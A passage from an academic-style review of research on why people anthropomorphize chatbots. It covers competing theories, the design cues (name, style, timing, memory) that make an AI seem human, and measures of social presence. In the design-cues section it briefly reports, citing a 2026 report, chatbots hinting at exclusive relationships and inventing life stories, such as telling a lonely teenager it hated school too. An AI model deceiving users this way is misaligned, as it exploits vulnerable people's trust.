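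The agreement between the two groups does not show mindlessness. Nobody asked the second group to list social cues, but its members still had to answer deliberate questions about pairs of devices, and it takes only a moment's thought to see that a smart speaker is more conversational than a book. Each person judged 19 of the 91 possible pairs, so if the groups were about equal in size, each figure averaged the answers of nearly 90 people. Such averages would probably agree closely however people reached their answers. The result would have supported the mindful explanation only if the two sets of judgements had been unrelated, and it is hard to see why thoughtful answers would differ that much.

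Mindless responses are hard to study partly because asking people about a response makes them think about it. Nass and Moon also admitted that CASA "fails to pinpoint precisely when and why mindless behavior will occur". They said that an object must offer "enough cues" but not how many are enough, so a defender of CASA can explain any failed experiment by saying that the cues were too weak.

### The three-factor theory

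*On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors to explain why people anthropomorphize much more on some occasions than on others.

One factor is that people know more about being human than about being anything else, so they readily use that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things. According to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley regards this step as automatic, and features such as eyes or a voice make it more likely. Another factor is the wish to predict and understand, which Waytz, in *Making meaning by seeing human*, calls a major determinant of anthropomorphism. If a printer jams at random, for example, calling it stubborn gives its owner some idea of what to expect. The last factor is the wish for company, which should lead people who lack human contact to look for it elsewhere.

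A new user who lives alone and has no idea how a chatbot works would therefore be especially likely to see Nora as human-like. In this theory, the user apologises because Nora seems like someone who might mind, whereas in the mindlessness account the user can apologise without attributing any human qualities to Nora. The theory also depends much less on the machine's design, since a strong enough wish for company could make up for a lack of human-like cues.

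The wish for company has received the most attention. *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) reported three studies that supported this explanation. In one, lonelier people attributed more human qualities to gadgets. In the others, the researchers made some participants feel disconnected from other people and measured participants' belief in supernatural agents such as God and how human-like they found their pets. The researchers concluded that lonely people can make themselves "a mindful gadget, a thoughtful pet, or a god" (quoted in *Solitude conjures imaginary companions*, 2010).

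The evidence about gadgets was the weakest of the three because it was correlational, while the claims about gods and pets had support from experiments with random assignment. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) later tested whether chronic loneliness was related to how people saw gadgets and pets, and to belief in supernatural beings. Their study was a Registered Report, meaning a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before they had any results. They found insufficient evidence that lonelier people anthropomorphize more.

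Xiao and colleagues did not repeat the experiments that made people feel lonely, and temporary loneliness may have effects that lasting loneliness does not. Jennifer Bartz of McGill University and her colleagues found that thinking about a loved one made people less inclined to anthropomorphize, which fits the theory, as the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to "Reconnect" Through Anthropomorphism*. But the evidence is now poor for people who have been lonely for months or years, and companion apps appeal to these people.

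In *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) had 473 Chinese undergraduates fill in paper questionnaires about the AI tool they used most. Students who saw their AI as more human-like also reported a stronger need to belong, with a correlation of 0.34 (about 12% shared variation). The need to belong is a wish for acceptance and connection, which differs from loneliness. A student with many friends can have a strong need to belong and still be content.

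Tian and colleagues proposed that seeing an AI as human-like leads people to like it, then to feel emotionally supported by it, and finally to have a stronger need to belong. The three-factor theory, which they cite in support, puts the need to belong first. The survey cannot show which order is right, because the students answered every question in one sitting. The mediation analysis cannot show this either, because it included a path between every pair of measures, and a model of that kind fits the same correlations equally well with the order reversed. It may also be that neither causes the other, and that some students simply gave higher ratings throughout.

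Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine whether feeling left out affects how human-like students find their AI, or the reverse. Researchers could run an experiment that makes some students feel left out, then ask how human-like their AI seems. A survey that followed new users for a year could at least show which measure tended to change first.

### Talking to the programmer

There may be less to explain than CASA implies, because a user who apologises to Nora may be thinking of Nora's makers, much as someone struggling with a confusing manual might curse its author. Researchers use the term *source orientation* for whom or what the user takes a message to come from.

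Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, ran two studies to test whether people using a computer have its programmer in mind. In the first, all participants had the same interaction with a computer, but some were told they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with the programmer who wrote the software. The two groups responded differently, which they should not have done if people think of the programmer anyway. The second study replaced the programmer with a hypothetical "networker", and the groups again differed. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source.

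These studies are good evidence that people treat the two descriptions differently, but weaker evidence of what people do when nobody describes the source. A user told nothing might think vaguely of a company and its staff, and mentioning a programmer could turn this into a much more vivid picture of one person. A third group told nothing about the source would have shown which of the other two groups such users resemble.

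Participants treated two voices on one computer as distinct agents, which also fits poorly with the programmer explanation, because the same people could have programmed both. Heyselaar's result fits it better, since a student thinking of the programmer would have been equally polite on either desktop. But the ratings would also have matched if nobody was being polite.

The explanation needs some adjustment for chatbots built on language models, because no programmer writes their replies. Users could still be addressing the company, particularly if they suspect its staff read the conversations.

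### Rules learned for machines

A person who has used a smart speaker for years may say "timer, ten minutes" without a greeting or a "please", a habit learned from using the speaker rather than from dealing with people. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) argues that such habits are common. It keeps the idea that people follow scripts mindlessly but drops the assumption that the scripts always come from human conversation.

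Gambino and colleagues base their case partly on how much more practice people now have with machines. For example, the share of American adults with a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 81% in 2019. They also cite studies in which responses changed with use. In one, people came to trust a smartphone assistant as a partner gradually, over two months, and in another, children's social responses to a robot declined over time.

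People also seem to expect different things from machines than from other people. Gambino and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot and a human followed the same conversational script. Participants' comments suggested that they felt connected to the robot but found the human impersonal. People may be impressed by a stilted conversation with a robot but disappointed by the same conversation with a person. Aharoni and Fridlund note that earlier studies with a human comparison group tended to find considerably weaker social behaviour towards computers.

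The proposal can explain these findings, but it could also explain almost any others, because it attributes treating a robot like a person to a human script and treating it differently to a machine script. A decline in children's interest could also be ordinary boredom. To test the idea, researchers would have to describe a machine script in advance and then show that people apply it to a device they have never used. Gambino and colleagues recognise that the first step is to find out what scripts exist, and they recommend open-ended methods and long-term studies. They also suggest that people who are used to giving orders to machines might start treating other people like computers.

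Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, tried to make CASA more testable by setting out nine propositions. The central ones are that the quality of cues should matter more than their quantity. Primary cues are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape, and any one of them should be enough to make a technology feel like a social being. Secondary cues, such as language, size and movement, should not be enough by themselves. A single face should therefore have more effect than several secondary cues.

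Lombard and Xu also use cues to reconcile mindlessness with anthropomorphism, each of which can explain responses to different machines. People respond without thinking to a machine with many strong cues, such as a lifelike android. Responding socially to a machine with few cues takes deliberate effort, as when drivers name cars they love.

Chatbots are a problem for this scheme. A text chatbot has little besides language, so it should have trouble seeming social, yet most participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study found one human-like. A face is supposed to be a primary cue, yet the photograph in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* did not seem to help without human-like wording. Neither study quite measured the feeling that the technology is a social being, which is what Lombard and Xu had in mind. Still, Lombard and Xu wrote before chatbots became fluent and probably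 ranked language too low.

Other researchers have studied the *machine heuristic*, a rule of thumb by which people judge something according to their stereotypes of machines. A reader who thinks that machines have no opinions may trust a news report more because a computer wrote it. *Machine heuristic* (Yang and Sundar, 2024) develops a seven-item scale to measure how strongly people hold such stereotypes, which include "rigid" and "superfluous" as well as "expert" and "fair".

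*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 291 American adults, found that people trusted a fact-checking system more when its interface brought the positive version of the heuristic to mind. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short post attributed to a journalist or an AI news bot. People who believed more strongly in the heuristic found the source more credible, but in the sample as a whole it made no difference whether the source was human or AI. The expected difference appeared only among strong believers, in an unplanned analysis. A belief about machines should not make a human journalist more credible, so the scale used to measure that belief may partly measure a general readiness to trust.

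Lee noticed that the machine heuristic and CASA cannot both be right as they stand. In *Minding the source* (Lee and Lin, 2025), an interview about her theoretical work, she points out that people rely most on rules of thumb when they are thinking least. Under the machine heuristic, a mindless user should therefore be especially quick to apply stereotypes about machines and treat Nora very differently from a person, but according to CASA, a mindless user treats Nora much like a person.

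Lee's solution is that people often don't think about whether a message comes from a human or a machine. They start to consider the source when something violates their expectations, and they apply the machine heuristic only then. For example, a user might chat with Nora for an hour as if with a friend, until Nora claims to have had toast for breakfast. The user then remembers that Nora is software and begins to judge its advice as coming from a machine.

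This model is more specific than most of the alternatives, and it suggests a simple experiment. Researchers could have a chatbot say something unexpected to half of its users and see whether they then rely more on their beliefs about machines. For the result to be convincing, the researchers would have to establish beforehand what users expect. Otherwise they could call any remark unexpected after seeing its effect. Lee says the model still needs empirical testing.

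### Where the predictions differ

The table shows what each explanation implies for four kinds of user. Some entries are inferences, because the theories do not always cover these cases. Existing results cover only parts of the table. Lombard and Xu cite a study in which people with more computer experience responded more warmly to a computer's flattery. This fits mindlessness better than the idea that experience replaces habits from dealing with humans with habits specific to machines. Mindlessness is hardest to defend in the last column, because people often behave differently when they believe their partner is human.

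| Explanation | Distracted users | Experienced users | Lonely users | Users told plainly that it is a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindless use of human scripts | more social | as social as anyone else | no particular difference | no change, since they already knew |
| Three-factor theory | see it as more human-like, because correcting a first impression takes effort | see it as less human-like, because they can understand and predict it | see it as more human-like | see it as somewhat less human-like, but may still want company |
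| Addressing the programmer | no clear prediction | no clear prediction | no clear prediction | no change, because they have its makers in mind |
| Scripts learned for machines | follow whichever habit is strongest | treat it less like a person | no clear prediction | little change if they already have habits for machines |
| Cue quality | respond mainly to strong cues, such as a face | differ from novices, in an unspecified direction | more social | still respond to strong cues |
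| Machine heuristic | rely more on stereotypes of machines | depends on what experience has taught them | no clear prediction | judge it by stereotypes of machines |
| Lee's model | treat human and machine sources alike | depends on whether it behaves as they expect | no clear prediction | change only if they start paying attention to the source |

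## Which design features make an AI seem human

Several of these explanations depend on human-like cues, but they differ on which cues matter. In experiments, the way a text chatbot converses has more effect on how human it seems than its name or picture does. Each feature on its own has a small effect, perhaps partly because most people already find an ordinary chatbot fairly human-like.

### Kinds of cue

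Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl (2021), whose work *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* summarises, divide the cues that a chatbot can give into three kinds.

| Kind of cue | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | name, gender, references to itself | Bank of America named its assistant Erica |
| Verbal | informal style, small talk, politeness, personal remarks | "That sounds like a hard week. How are you holding up?" |
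| Non-verbal | emojis, delayed replies, typing indicators | three moving dots before a reply appears |

Other researchers classify these features differently. Feine and colleagues (2019), whose scheme appears in *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), distinguish verbal, visual, auditory and invisible cues. Their scheme covers voice and counts reply time as an invisible cue. *Humanizing Machines* adds apparent reasoning ability and treats the combined strength of all the cues as a single setting that designers can raise or lower.

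The effect of a human-like cue can depend on which other cues are present, so human-likeness is hard to treat as a single setting. In experiments by Seeger and colleagues, non-verbal cues alone made a chatbot seem less human, but they made it seem more human when combined with a human identity or human-like wording. A pause and a smiley may seem natural from a chatty chatbot called "Emma" but odd from an anonymous help form.

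These schemes mostly cover what a user can see or hear during one conversation. They have no obvious place for memory, as when Nora brings up last week's job interview, or for initiative, as when Nora sends the first message. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) adds relational cues, which include hinting that the relationship is exclusive and inventing life stories that create false common ground, as when a chatbot tells a lonely teenager that it hated school too.

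*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* argues that an AI's place in the user's social life now matters more than anything on the screen. Co-author Leonardo Borges built an assistant called Liv, gave it a phone number and added it to group chats with his friends. One friend asked Liv why it had not reacted to a photo of her baby, and Borges thought she was hurt. But Liv also had a name, a picture and a sense of humour modelled on Borges's own. There was no comparison version without the phone number or the place in the group, so the episode cannot show which feature prompted the friend's reaction.

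### What users notice

In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, 1,100 participants described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Their answers show which features users notice for themselves. The researchers listed the themes in a sample of the answers, then added ten from existing theory, such as morality and consciousness. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label every answer with the themes on this list.

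Participants mentioned conversation flow most often (32.1%), followed by how well the chatbot understood the user's perspective (24.4%), reply speed (22.5%) and authenticity (18.4%). Only 8.8% mentioned intelligence and 5.5% empathy. Consciousness, warmth, morality and having a soul were each mentioned by fewer than 0.5%.

The percentages count mentions in either direction, so the 22.5% includes people who thought the replies came too fast for a human as well as any who found the timing natural. The labelling was also rough. When two researchers labelled the same 100 participants' answers, their average agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model scored 0.53 out of 1 against their combined labels. Small differences, such as the one between perspective-taking and reply speed, therefore mean little, but labelling errors are much less likely to explain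 a gap as wide as the one between conversation flow and consciousness.

On the rating scales, by contrast, 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious, 90% as intelligent and 78% as empathetic. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the scales may have prompted participants to think of these qualities. This is plausible, but the open question was about what had made the chatbot seem human, which invites people to give evidence rather than conclusions. Even participants who firmly believed the chatbot was conscious might therefore have mentioned only the behaviour that led them to think so.

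The second study gives a better reason to doubt the consciousness ratings. Its most human-like chatbot scored higher than the plainest one on human-likeness but not on consciousness. If the two ratings measured the same impression, both should have been higher. Some participants may have taken "conscious" to mean attentive, or given a high rating to show that they liked the chatbot.

The 75% figure therefore doesn't show that three in four users believe chatbots have experiences. A questionnaire would come closer to measuring that belief if it defined the word and let people answer that they had never thought about it. Researchers also lose information if they average such items into one anthropomorphism score, because items that stay the same can mask a change in another. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues kept their ten items separate for this reason.

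Participants with a lot of AI experience and those with little rated the chatbot about equally human-like. This is some evidence against the idea that experience makes a machine seem less like a person, although the researchers did not control how much experience participants had. Men and women also gave similar ratings. Ratings rose with age until roughly the late forties and then fell. In future, 76.2% of participants would prefer an even more human-like chatbot.

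### Adding human-like features

The two sets of cues in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second study came partly from these answers. The *design* bundle included the name, informal style and varying reply times, as well as a human emoji in place of a robot and replies of varying length. The *sociability* bundle included warmth and follow-up questions, and let the chatbot adapt its personality to the user's style. In this two-by-two experiment, the four versions of the chatbot had one bundle, both or neither, so the study could measure each bundle's effect separately and test whether the bundles strengthen or weaken each other.

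Compared with the plain version, the design bundle raised perceived human-likeness by 0.204 points on the five-point scale, and the sociability bundle raised it by 0.181. Together they raised it by 0.386 points, almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Neither bundle's effect appeared to depend on the other, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out a moderate interaction.

The experiment tested identity, verbal and non-verbal cues as a bundle, so it cannot show which of them were responsible for the effect. The informal style may account for nearly all of it and the name for none, or the reverse.

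Seven of the ten ratings rose with human-likeness. The other three, consciousness, intelligence and competence, did not. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, found a similar pattern across more than 2,000 conversations. Warmth and *cognitive empathy* (understanding another person's point of view) predicted how human a chatbot seemed. Competence predicted trust and usefulness but not human-likeness.

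The most human-like version also led people to write more (d = 0.25). The paper's text describes this as a difference in the number of messages, but a chart caption describes it as a difference in their average length. The chatbot also wrote more, although the researchers had not instructed it to.

In the trust game, participants entrusted points to the chatbot, the researchers tripled those points, and the chatbot decided how many to return. Human-like design had almost no effect on how many points participants entrusted (d = 0.002). With about 600 people per version, a true difference much above d = 0.1 is unlikely.

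This is good evidence about the game but weaker evidence about trust in general. The researchers told participants that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points, which gave them a reason to ignore its friendliness. People also trust chatbots to be accurate or to keep a secret, and neither has much to do with sharing points. However, participants rated how much they trusted the chatbot, and those ratings did not rise significantly in the whole sample either.

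### Brazil and Japan

The overall averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design made people more willing to use the chatbot again and more likely to think it would make a good friend. They also wrote more and said they trusted it more. In Japan, the design bundle without the sociability bundle made people less willing to use the chatbot again, less likely to see it as a friend, and less trusting of it.

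Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users' familiarity with human-like machines has made them quicker to notice when a machine seems inauthentic. But earlier in the paper, they suggest that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects might make people more open to human-like AI. Between them, these two ideas could explain a result in either direction. The informal style may be a simpler explanation, because casual Japanese from a stranger can sound rude.

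The differences between countries may also be partly due to chance. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40, which is larger than the effect of both bundles on human-likeness in the whole sample (0.32). Comparing six outcomes across six countries and three versions produces 108 estimates, and about five of these would be statistically significant by chance even if human-like design had no effect anywhere. When several related outcomes move together in one country, the evidence is weaker than it appears because the same people supplied all of them.

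A significant effect in one country but not in another also does not show that the countries differ. To show a difference, researchers have to compare the two effects directly. With groups of this size, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.56, which is very large for this kind of research.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say they present these results "not to draw definitive country-level conclusions", but in their discussion they write that there is "compelling evidence" that there is no universal experience of AI. The first study is better evidence for that claim than these results are, since average ratings of the same chatbot differed considerably between countries. A larger experiment is needed to support the claim that a design which builds trust in one country destroys it in another. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also write in the abstract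 that human-like design increased anthropomorphism in every country sampled, which overstates the results for Egypt, India and Japan.

### How far the results reach

The participants chatted by text with GPT-4o (August 2024 version) for about four minutes on harmless topics such as food. A null result for trust in these conditions is weak evidence about someone who asks for medical advice during a crisis, or who has confided in the same chatbot for a year. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a voice or a body might have stronger effects.

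OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, and a newer model could change the results in either direction. A name and some warmth may add less to a chatbot that already converses very naturally, but a more capable model might follow instructions to be warm more convincingly.

The researchers excluded about a third of the participants in the second study, mostly for failing attention checks. They wrote their analysis plan beforehand but never formally registered it because of an upload problem. These points don't seriously weaken the main results, which are simple comparisons of large groups, but they are further reasons for caution about the country results.

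### Names, faces and wording

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* comes closer to separating the effects of these features because it divided its 1,256 participants among every combination of name, picture and style. On average, a human-like style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.290 points on a seven-point scale, and a human photograph raised it by 0.204 points, though the photograph's effect was of borderline statistical significance. Replacing a bot code with the name "David" raised it by 0.007 points. Given the large sample, the name's true effect is unlikely to be above about d = 0.12.

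The table puts the two experiments on the same scale. The values for Schimmelpfennig and colleagues come from converting their published results.

| Feature | Experiment | Effect on perceived human-likeness (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Human name | *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* | 0.005 |
| Human photograph | *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* | 0.13 |
| Human-like style | *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* | 0.18 |
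| Design bundle | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | 0.17 |
| Sociability bundle | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | 0.15 |
| Both bundles | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | 0.32 |

Even "style" here combined a friendly tone, small talk and a pause marked by thinking dots. Araujo's 2018 experiment changed the name and tone together, so it cannot separate their effects.

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, participants who found the adviser more human-like reported much more emotional trust in it (a correlation of 0.59), but none of the three features had a significant effect on trust. Even if the whole correlation were causal, a human-like style would raise emotional trust by only 0.18 × 0.59 ≈ 0.11 standard deviations, and the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect that small. The cues may affect trust slightly, or trusting people may just find advisers more human-like.

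A human name and face may do more when the chatbot's conversation is also sociable. Tsai and Chuan (2024), in *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?*, built Taiwanese chatbots for the drinks brand Red Bull. Some had a human name and face, while others were openly "the Red Bull bot". The more sociable versions asked how people's day was going, sent memes to cheer them up, and joked about needing a Red Bull when they failed to understand a message. Sociable conversation had clear advantages, but the human name and face did not always help. Tsai and Chuan concluded that designers should use a human name and face only with plenty of social conversation.

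They measured warmth and attitudes to the brand, so their results are only indirect evidence about human-likeness, but they are consistent with the results for "David". In both experiments, a human identity was of little benefit to a chatbot that talked like a machine. A person's name and photograph may lead users to expect human conversation and so make a stiff reply more disappointing.

How people respond to a chatbot's personal disclosures may also depend on its appearance. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, participants responded differently to the same disclosures depending on how human the chatbot looked. The result for human-likeness itself was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so it is only tentative.

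### Timing and voice

Reply speed was among the features users mentioned most, and it is easy to vary without changing any words. *Beyond Words* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which chatbots that delayed their replies seemed more human than chatbots that answered almost instantly. In some of these experiments, the delay depended on how complex the messages were, as it would for a person typing. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that users prefer a short delay to a long one or none, and find it more realistic.

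People may now interpret a chatbot's delay as a sign of deliberation. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan and Yin (2026) had a language model start its reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Participants tended to think the AI was deliberating, though the longer waits sometimes frustrated them. A delay can thus improve people's opinion of a chatbot without making it seem human, because people expect a machine to need time for a hard problem too.

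Imitating human mistakes can backfire. Some participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study associated typos with humans, but *Mitigating Response Delays* cites an experiment in which typos made a chatbot seem less human. A hidden person played the chatbot in that experiment. People who believe they are talking to software may see a typo as a malfunction.

Voice is harder to study separately, because a spoken chatbot's manner usually changes along with its sound. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study, compared an "engaging" and a "neutral" version of ChatGPT's voice mode. The engaging version was told to express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions, and the neutral version was told to be formal and efficient. If people found the engaging version more human-like, the words could explain it as easily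 as the voice. Lee's 2010 comparison of recorded and synthetic speech came closer to testing sound alone, but synthetic voices were far more robotic then.

Other experiments have measured trust. In one, cited in *Talking body*, a "smiling" voice increased people's trust in an agent, even after they had evidence that it was untrustworthy. In another, described in the review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance did not affect trusting behaviour. Lombard and Xu may be right that a human voice is a particularly strong cue, but these results do not show whether that is true for current chatbots.

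### Memory and initiative

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a chatbot's memory with 992 people, who discussed relationships with it for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the user's previous conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire the user had completed beforehand, and a third received no information about the user.

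Participants whose chatbot had a memory felt considerably more strongly than the comparison group that it knew them and tailored its answers to them (d = 0.67), but they felt no closer to it. Average closeness was 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. They also found the chatbot no more friendly, kind or pleasant. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session in every group, with or without memory.

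Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that remembers yesterday's conversation behaves more like a human than one that draws on a questionnaire. They did not test this directly. Human-likeness also differs from closeness, since a shop assistant who remembers a customer's name is human but need not be a friend. They also describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues in which memory made people more likely to see an AI as a friend than as a tool, and to think that AI is conscious, but did not make the AI more appealing. Memory may therefore affect what people think a chatbot is more than how they feel about it.

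In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025), people talked with agents that differed in how readily they joined a conversation. The most talkative agent, the "Non-stop Chatter", had a median social presence rating of 6, compared with 5.5 for an agent that was more selective about when to speak. But participants complained that the Non-stop Chatter interrupted people and raised irrelevant topics, and one compared it to an overeager language-exchange partner.

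### Taking human-like features away

Developers who worry that human-like chatbots mislead people could try to make the chatbots seem less human. In the first of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' studies, the chatbot's instructions ruled out claiming a body or emotions, but most people still found it human-like. The study didn't include a version that could make such claims, so we don't know how much the instructions helped.

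The second study can also be read as a test of removing both bundles, which lowered human-likeness only modestly. The plain version still used GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, and still answered in fluent sentences. Users mentioned conversation flow more than any other feature, and a developer cannot remove it without making the chatbot worse.

*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) explores a way to make a language model seem less human without changing its wording. The interface shows several answers to the same question at once, which no human could produce. This also reveals how much the model's answers vary. The paper notes that research on making language models seem less human is scarce.

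More research exists on how people write about AI, for example whether a news story says that a model "thinks" or "calculates", than on how chatbots word their own replies. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) cites two recent experiments in which human-like or trust-related wording made no overall difference to how people judged AI products. These results do not apply to a chatbot's own replies, because a user encounters the chatbot's manner in every message, while a sentence in a product description is easy to forget.

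Researchers could run a direct test by removing the apologies, expressions of feeling and uses of "I" from a set of chatbot replies, while keeping the information and length the same. They could then ask people how human the original and edited replies seemed.

### Measuring human-like language

Counts of human-like features in a text can mislead. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) compared people's replies in online caregiver communities with replies from three language models instructed to write like peers. Words such as "I" and "my" made up about 4.2% of the human replies, 1.7% of Llama's, 0.9% of MedGemma's and 0.2% of GPT's. The people supported each other partly by talking about their own lives, while the models talked about the reader, using "you" about twice as often as the humans did.

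By this count, the models' replies were quite unlike human ones, but their constant attention to the reader could make them seem more understanding. The count also gives every "I" equal weight, though a single claim to have nursed a sick parent probably suggests a human author more strongly than a dozen uses of "I can help with that".

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) shows that people do not necessarily rely on the features that distinguish AI from humans. A statistical model could distinguish AI from human partners fairly well using features of their conversations. A more conversational style and a higher score for tone both pointed to an AI, but participants made little use of these clues when guessing. A program that detects machine-written text is therefore a poor guide to which texts readers will think are human.

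### What the meta-analyses add

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are more favourable to human-like design than the recent experiments. *Talking body* cites one of 78 robot studies, with about 6,000 participants, that found a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses, including trust. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* describes another, by Blut and colleagues (2021), which covered 108 samples of people using robots, chatbots and other service technology. In that analysis, human-like design was associated with a moderately stronger intention to use the technology.

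In Blut and colleagues' analysis, the effect on intention worked more through perceived intelligence and usefulness than through rapport. This may help explain why trust did not rise in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, where the most human-like chatbot seemed no more intelligent or competent than the plain one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Human-like features may have raised perceived capability more for many of the robots and older chatbots in the meta-analyses, since natural speech impresses people who expect a machine to fail.

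*A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* pooled 82 samples from customer service research. Emotional messages, cues of social presence and combinations of cues all had significant effects on how human a chatbot seemed. This fits the evidence that a chatbot's conversation matters more than its name.

*Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 experiments on conversational skills such as empathy, humour and small talk, with 4,525 participants. It excluded experiments on names and appearance. The skills improved people's opinions of health chatbots by 0.45 standard deviations. The effect on use, which combined actual engagement with intentions, was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, −0.05 to 0.26, just includes the increase of 0.25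 in how much people wrote to Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' most human-like chatbot. The search covered studies published up to the end of 2023, so most of the chatbots were probably much less fluent than GPT-4o.

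## Social presence and what it does

Many researchers use social presence, the feeling of being with another social being, to explain how human-like design affects trust, liking and loyalty. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests. Researchers have also measured social presence in such different ways that their results are hard to compare.

### From telephones to chatbots

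The term "social presence" comes from research on how people communicate at a distance. Short, Williams and Christie (1976), in *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications*, defined it as how salient the other person is in an interaction, and how salient the relationship becomes as a result. They treated it mainly as a quality of the medium. On this view, a video call has more social presence than a phone call because it shows the other person's face, and a phone call has more than a letter because it conveys their tone of voice.

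Text should therefore be a poor medium for sensing another person, but two studies of tone suggest that people can convey a good deal of themselves without a voice or a face. *“I get u”. People correctly interpret the tone of text messages* (Pollmann and Roos, 2025) tested whether people misread each other's tone when they have only words to go on. Recipients were asked how positive or negative a text message or email was, and senders were asked what they had intended. Their answers matched closely in both studies, each with about 350 recipients. However, reading tone correctly isn't the same as feeling that someone is there.

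Weng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *面向新型人机关系的社会临场感*, reviewed 77 papers on social presence in people's interactions with machines. In most of the earlier work, people communicated with each other through computers, and social presence meant sensing the person at the other end. Research on robots and on-screen characters then applied the concept to interactions with no other person involved. In 2017, van Doorn and colleagues introduced "automated social presence", the extent to which technology makes customers feel that another social entity is with them.

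This changed what researchers ask as well as what they study. Researchers can ask how vividly a caller senses the sister she has phoned, because the caller knows that her sister exists. Users who chat with Nora know that no person is there, so the question becomes whether they feel any company at all.

### What the questionnaires ask

Short and colleagues had people rate a medium on pairs of adjectives. In *The Influence of Anthropomorphism on Mental Models of Agents and Avatars*, Nowak (2000) instead asked about *copresence*, a feeling of connection between two partners, and took many of the items from a 1987 questionnaire about conversations between people. In *Living up to the chatbot hype*, Araujo (2018) adapted a scale from research on robots. Araujo also measured human-likeness with Kim and Sundar's adjectives for mindless anthropomorphism and with a scale by Powers and Kiesler on which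 people rate human-likeness directly.

| Scale | Examples of what it asks | What respondents judge |
|---|---|---|
| Short and colleagues: social presence | unsociable or sociable, cold or warm, impersonal or personal | a medium, such as the telephone |
| Nowak: copresence | whether the partner seemed interested or created distance; whether the respondent wanted a deeper relationship | the partner and themselves |
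| Araujo: social presence | how far they felt they were with "an intelligent being", were alone, or were getting a response | their own experience |
| Kim and Sundar: mindless anthropomorphism | likeable, sociable, friendly, personal | the chatbot |
| Powers and Kiesler: human-likeness | human-like or machine-like, natural or unnatural, lifelike or artificial | the chatbot |

"Sociable" and "personal" appear both in the oldest scale of social presence and in Kim and Sundar's scale of anthropomorphism. The same answer could therefore count as presence in one study and as anthropomorphism in another. Nowak's items also overlap with anthropomorphism, because a respondent who says that software was interested in the conversation is already anthropomorphizing it.

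Araujo's items come closer to measuring the feeling of company, and the item about being alone does so most clearly. The item about the chatbot responding does so less clearly, because any working chatbot responds to its user. The item about "an intelligent being" partly measures how clever the chatbot seems.

In its statement *Presence defined*, the International Society for Presence Research (ISPR) advises researchers to distinguish presence from its causes and effects. Adjectives such as "warm" make this difficult, because a chatbot's warmth might create a feeling of company or result from it. In *Toward a More Robust Theory and Measure of Social Presence*, Biocca, Harms and Burgoon (2003) criticised the existing measures and proposed criteria for better ones, but Araujo was still calling for new methods fifteen years later.

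### Does a human face help?

Nowak tested whether a more human-like image makes a partner feel more present. Each of 134 students looked at a virtual meeting room on a computer and spoke through a microphone to a possible partner for an online scavenger hunt. The partner was a recording of a woman introducing herself and describing her internet skills. Some students saw the face of a brown-haired woman, some saw an abstract face with little more than eyes and a mouth, and some saw only the room. Nowak also told some students that the partner was a person and others that it was a bot, which made no detectable difference.

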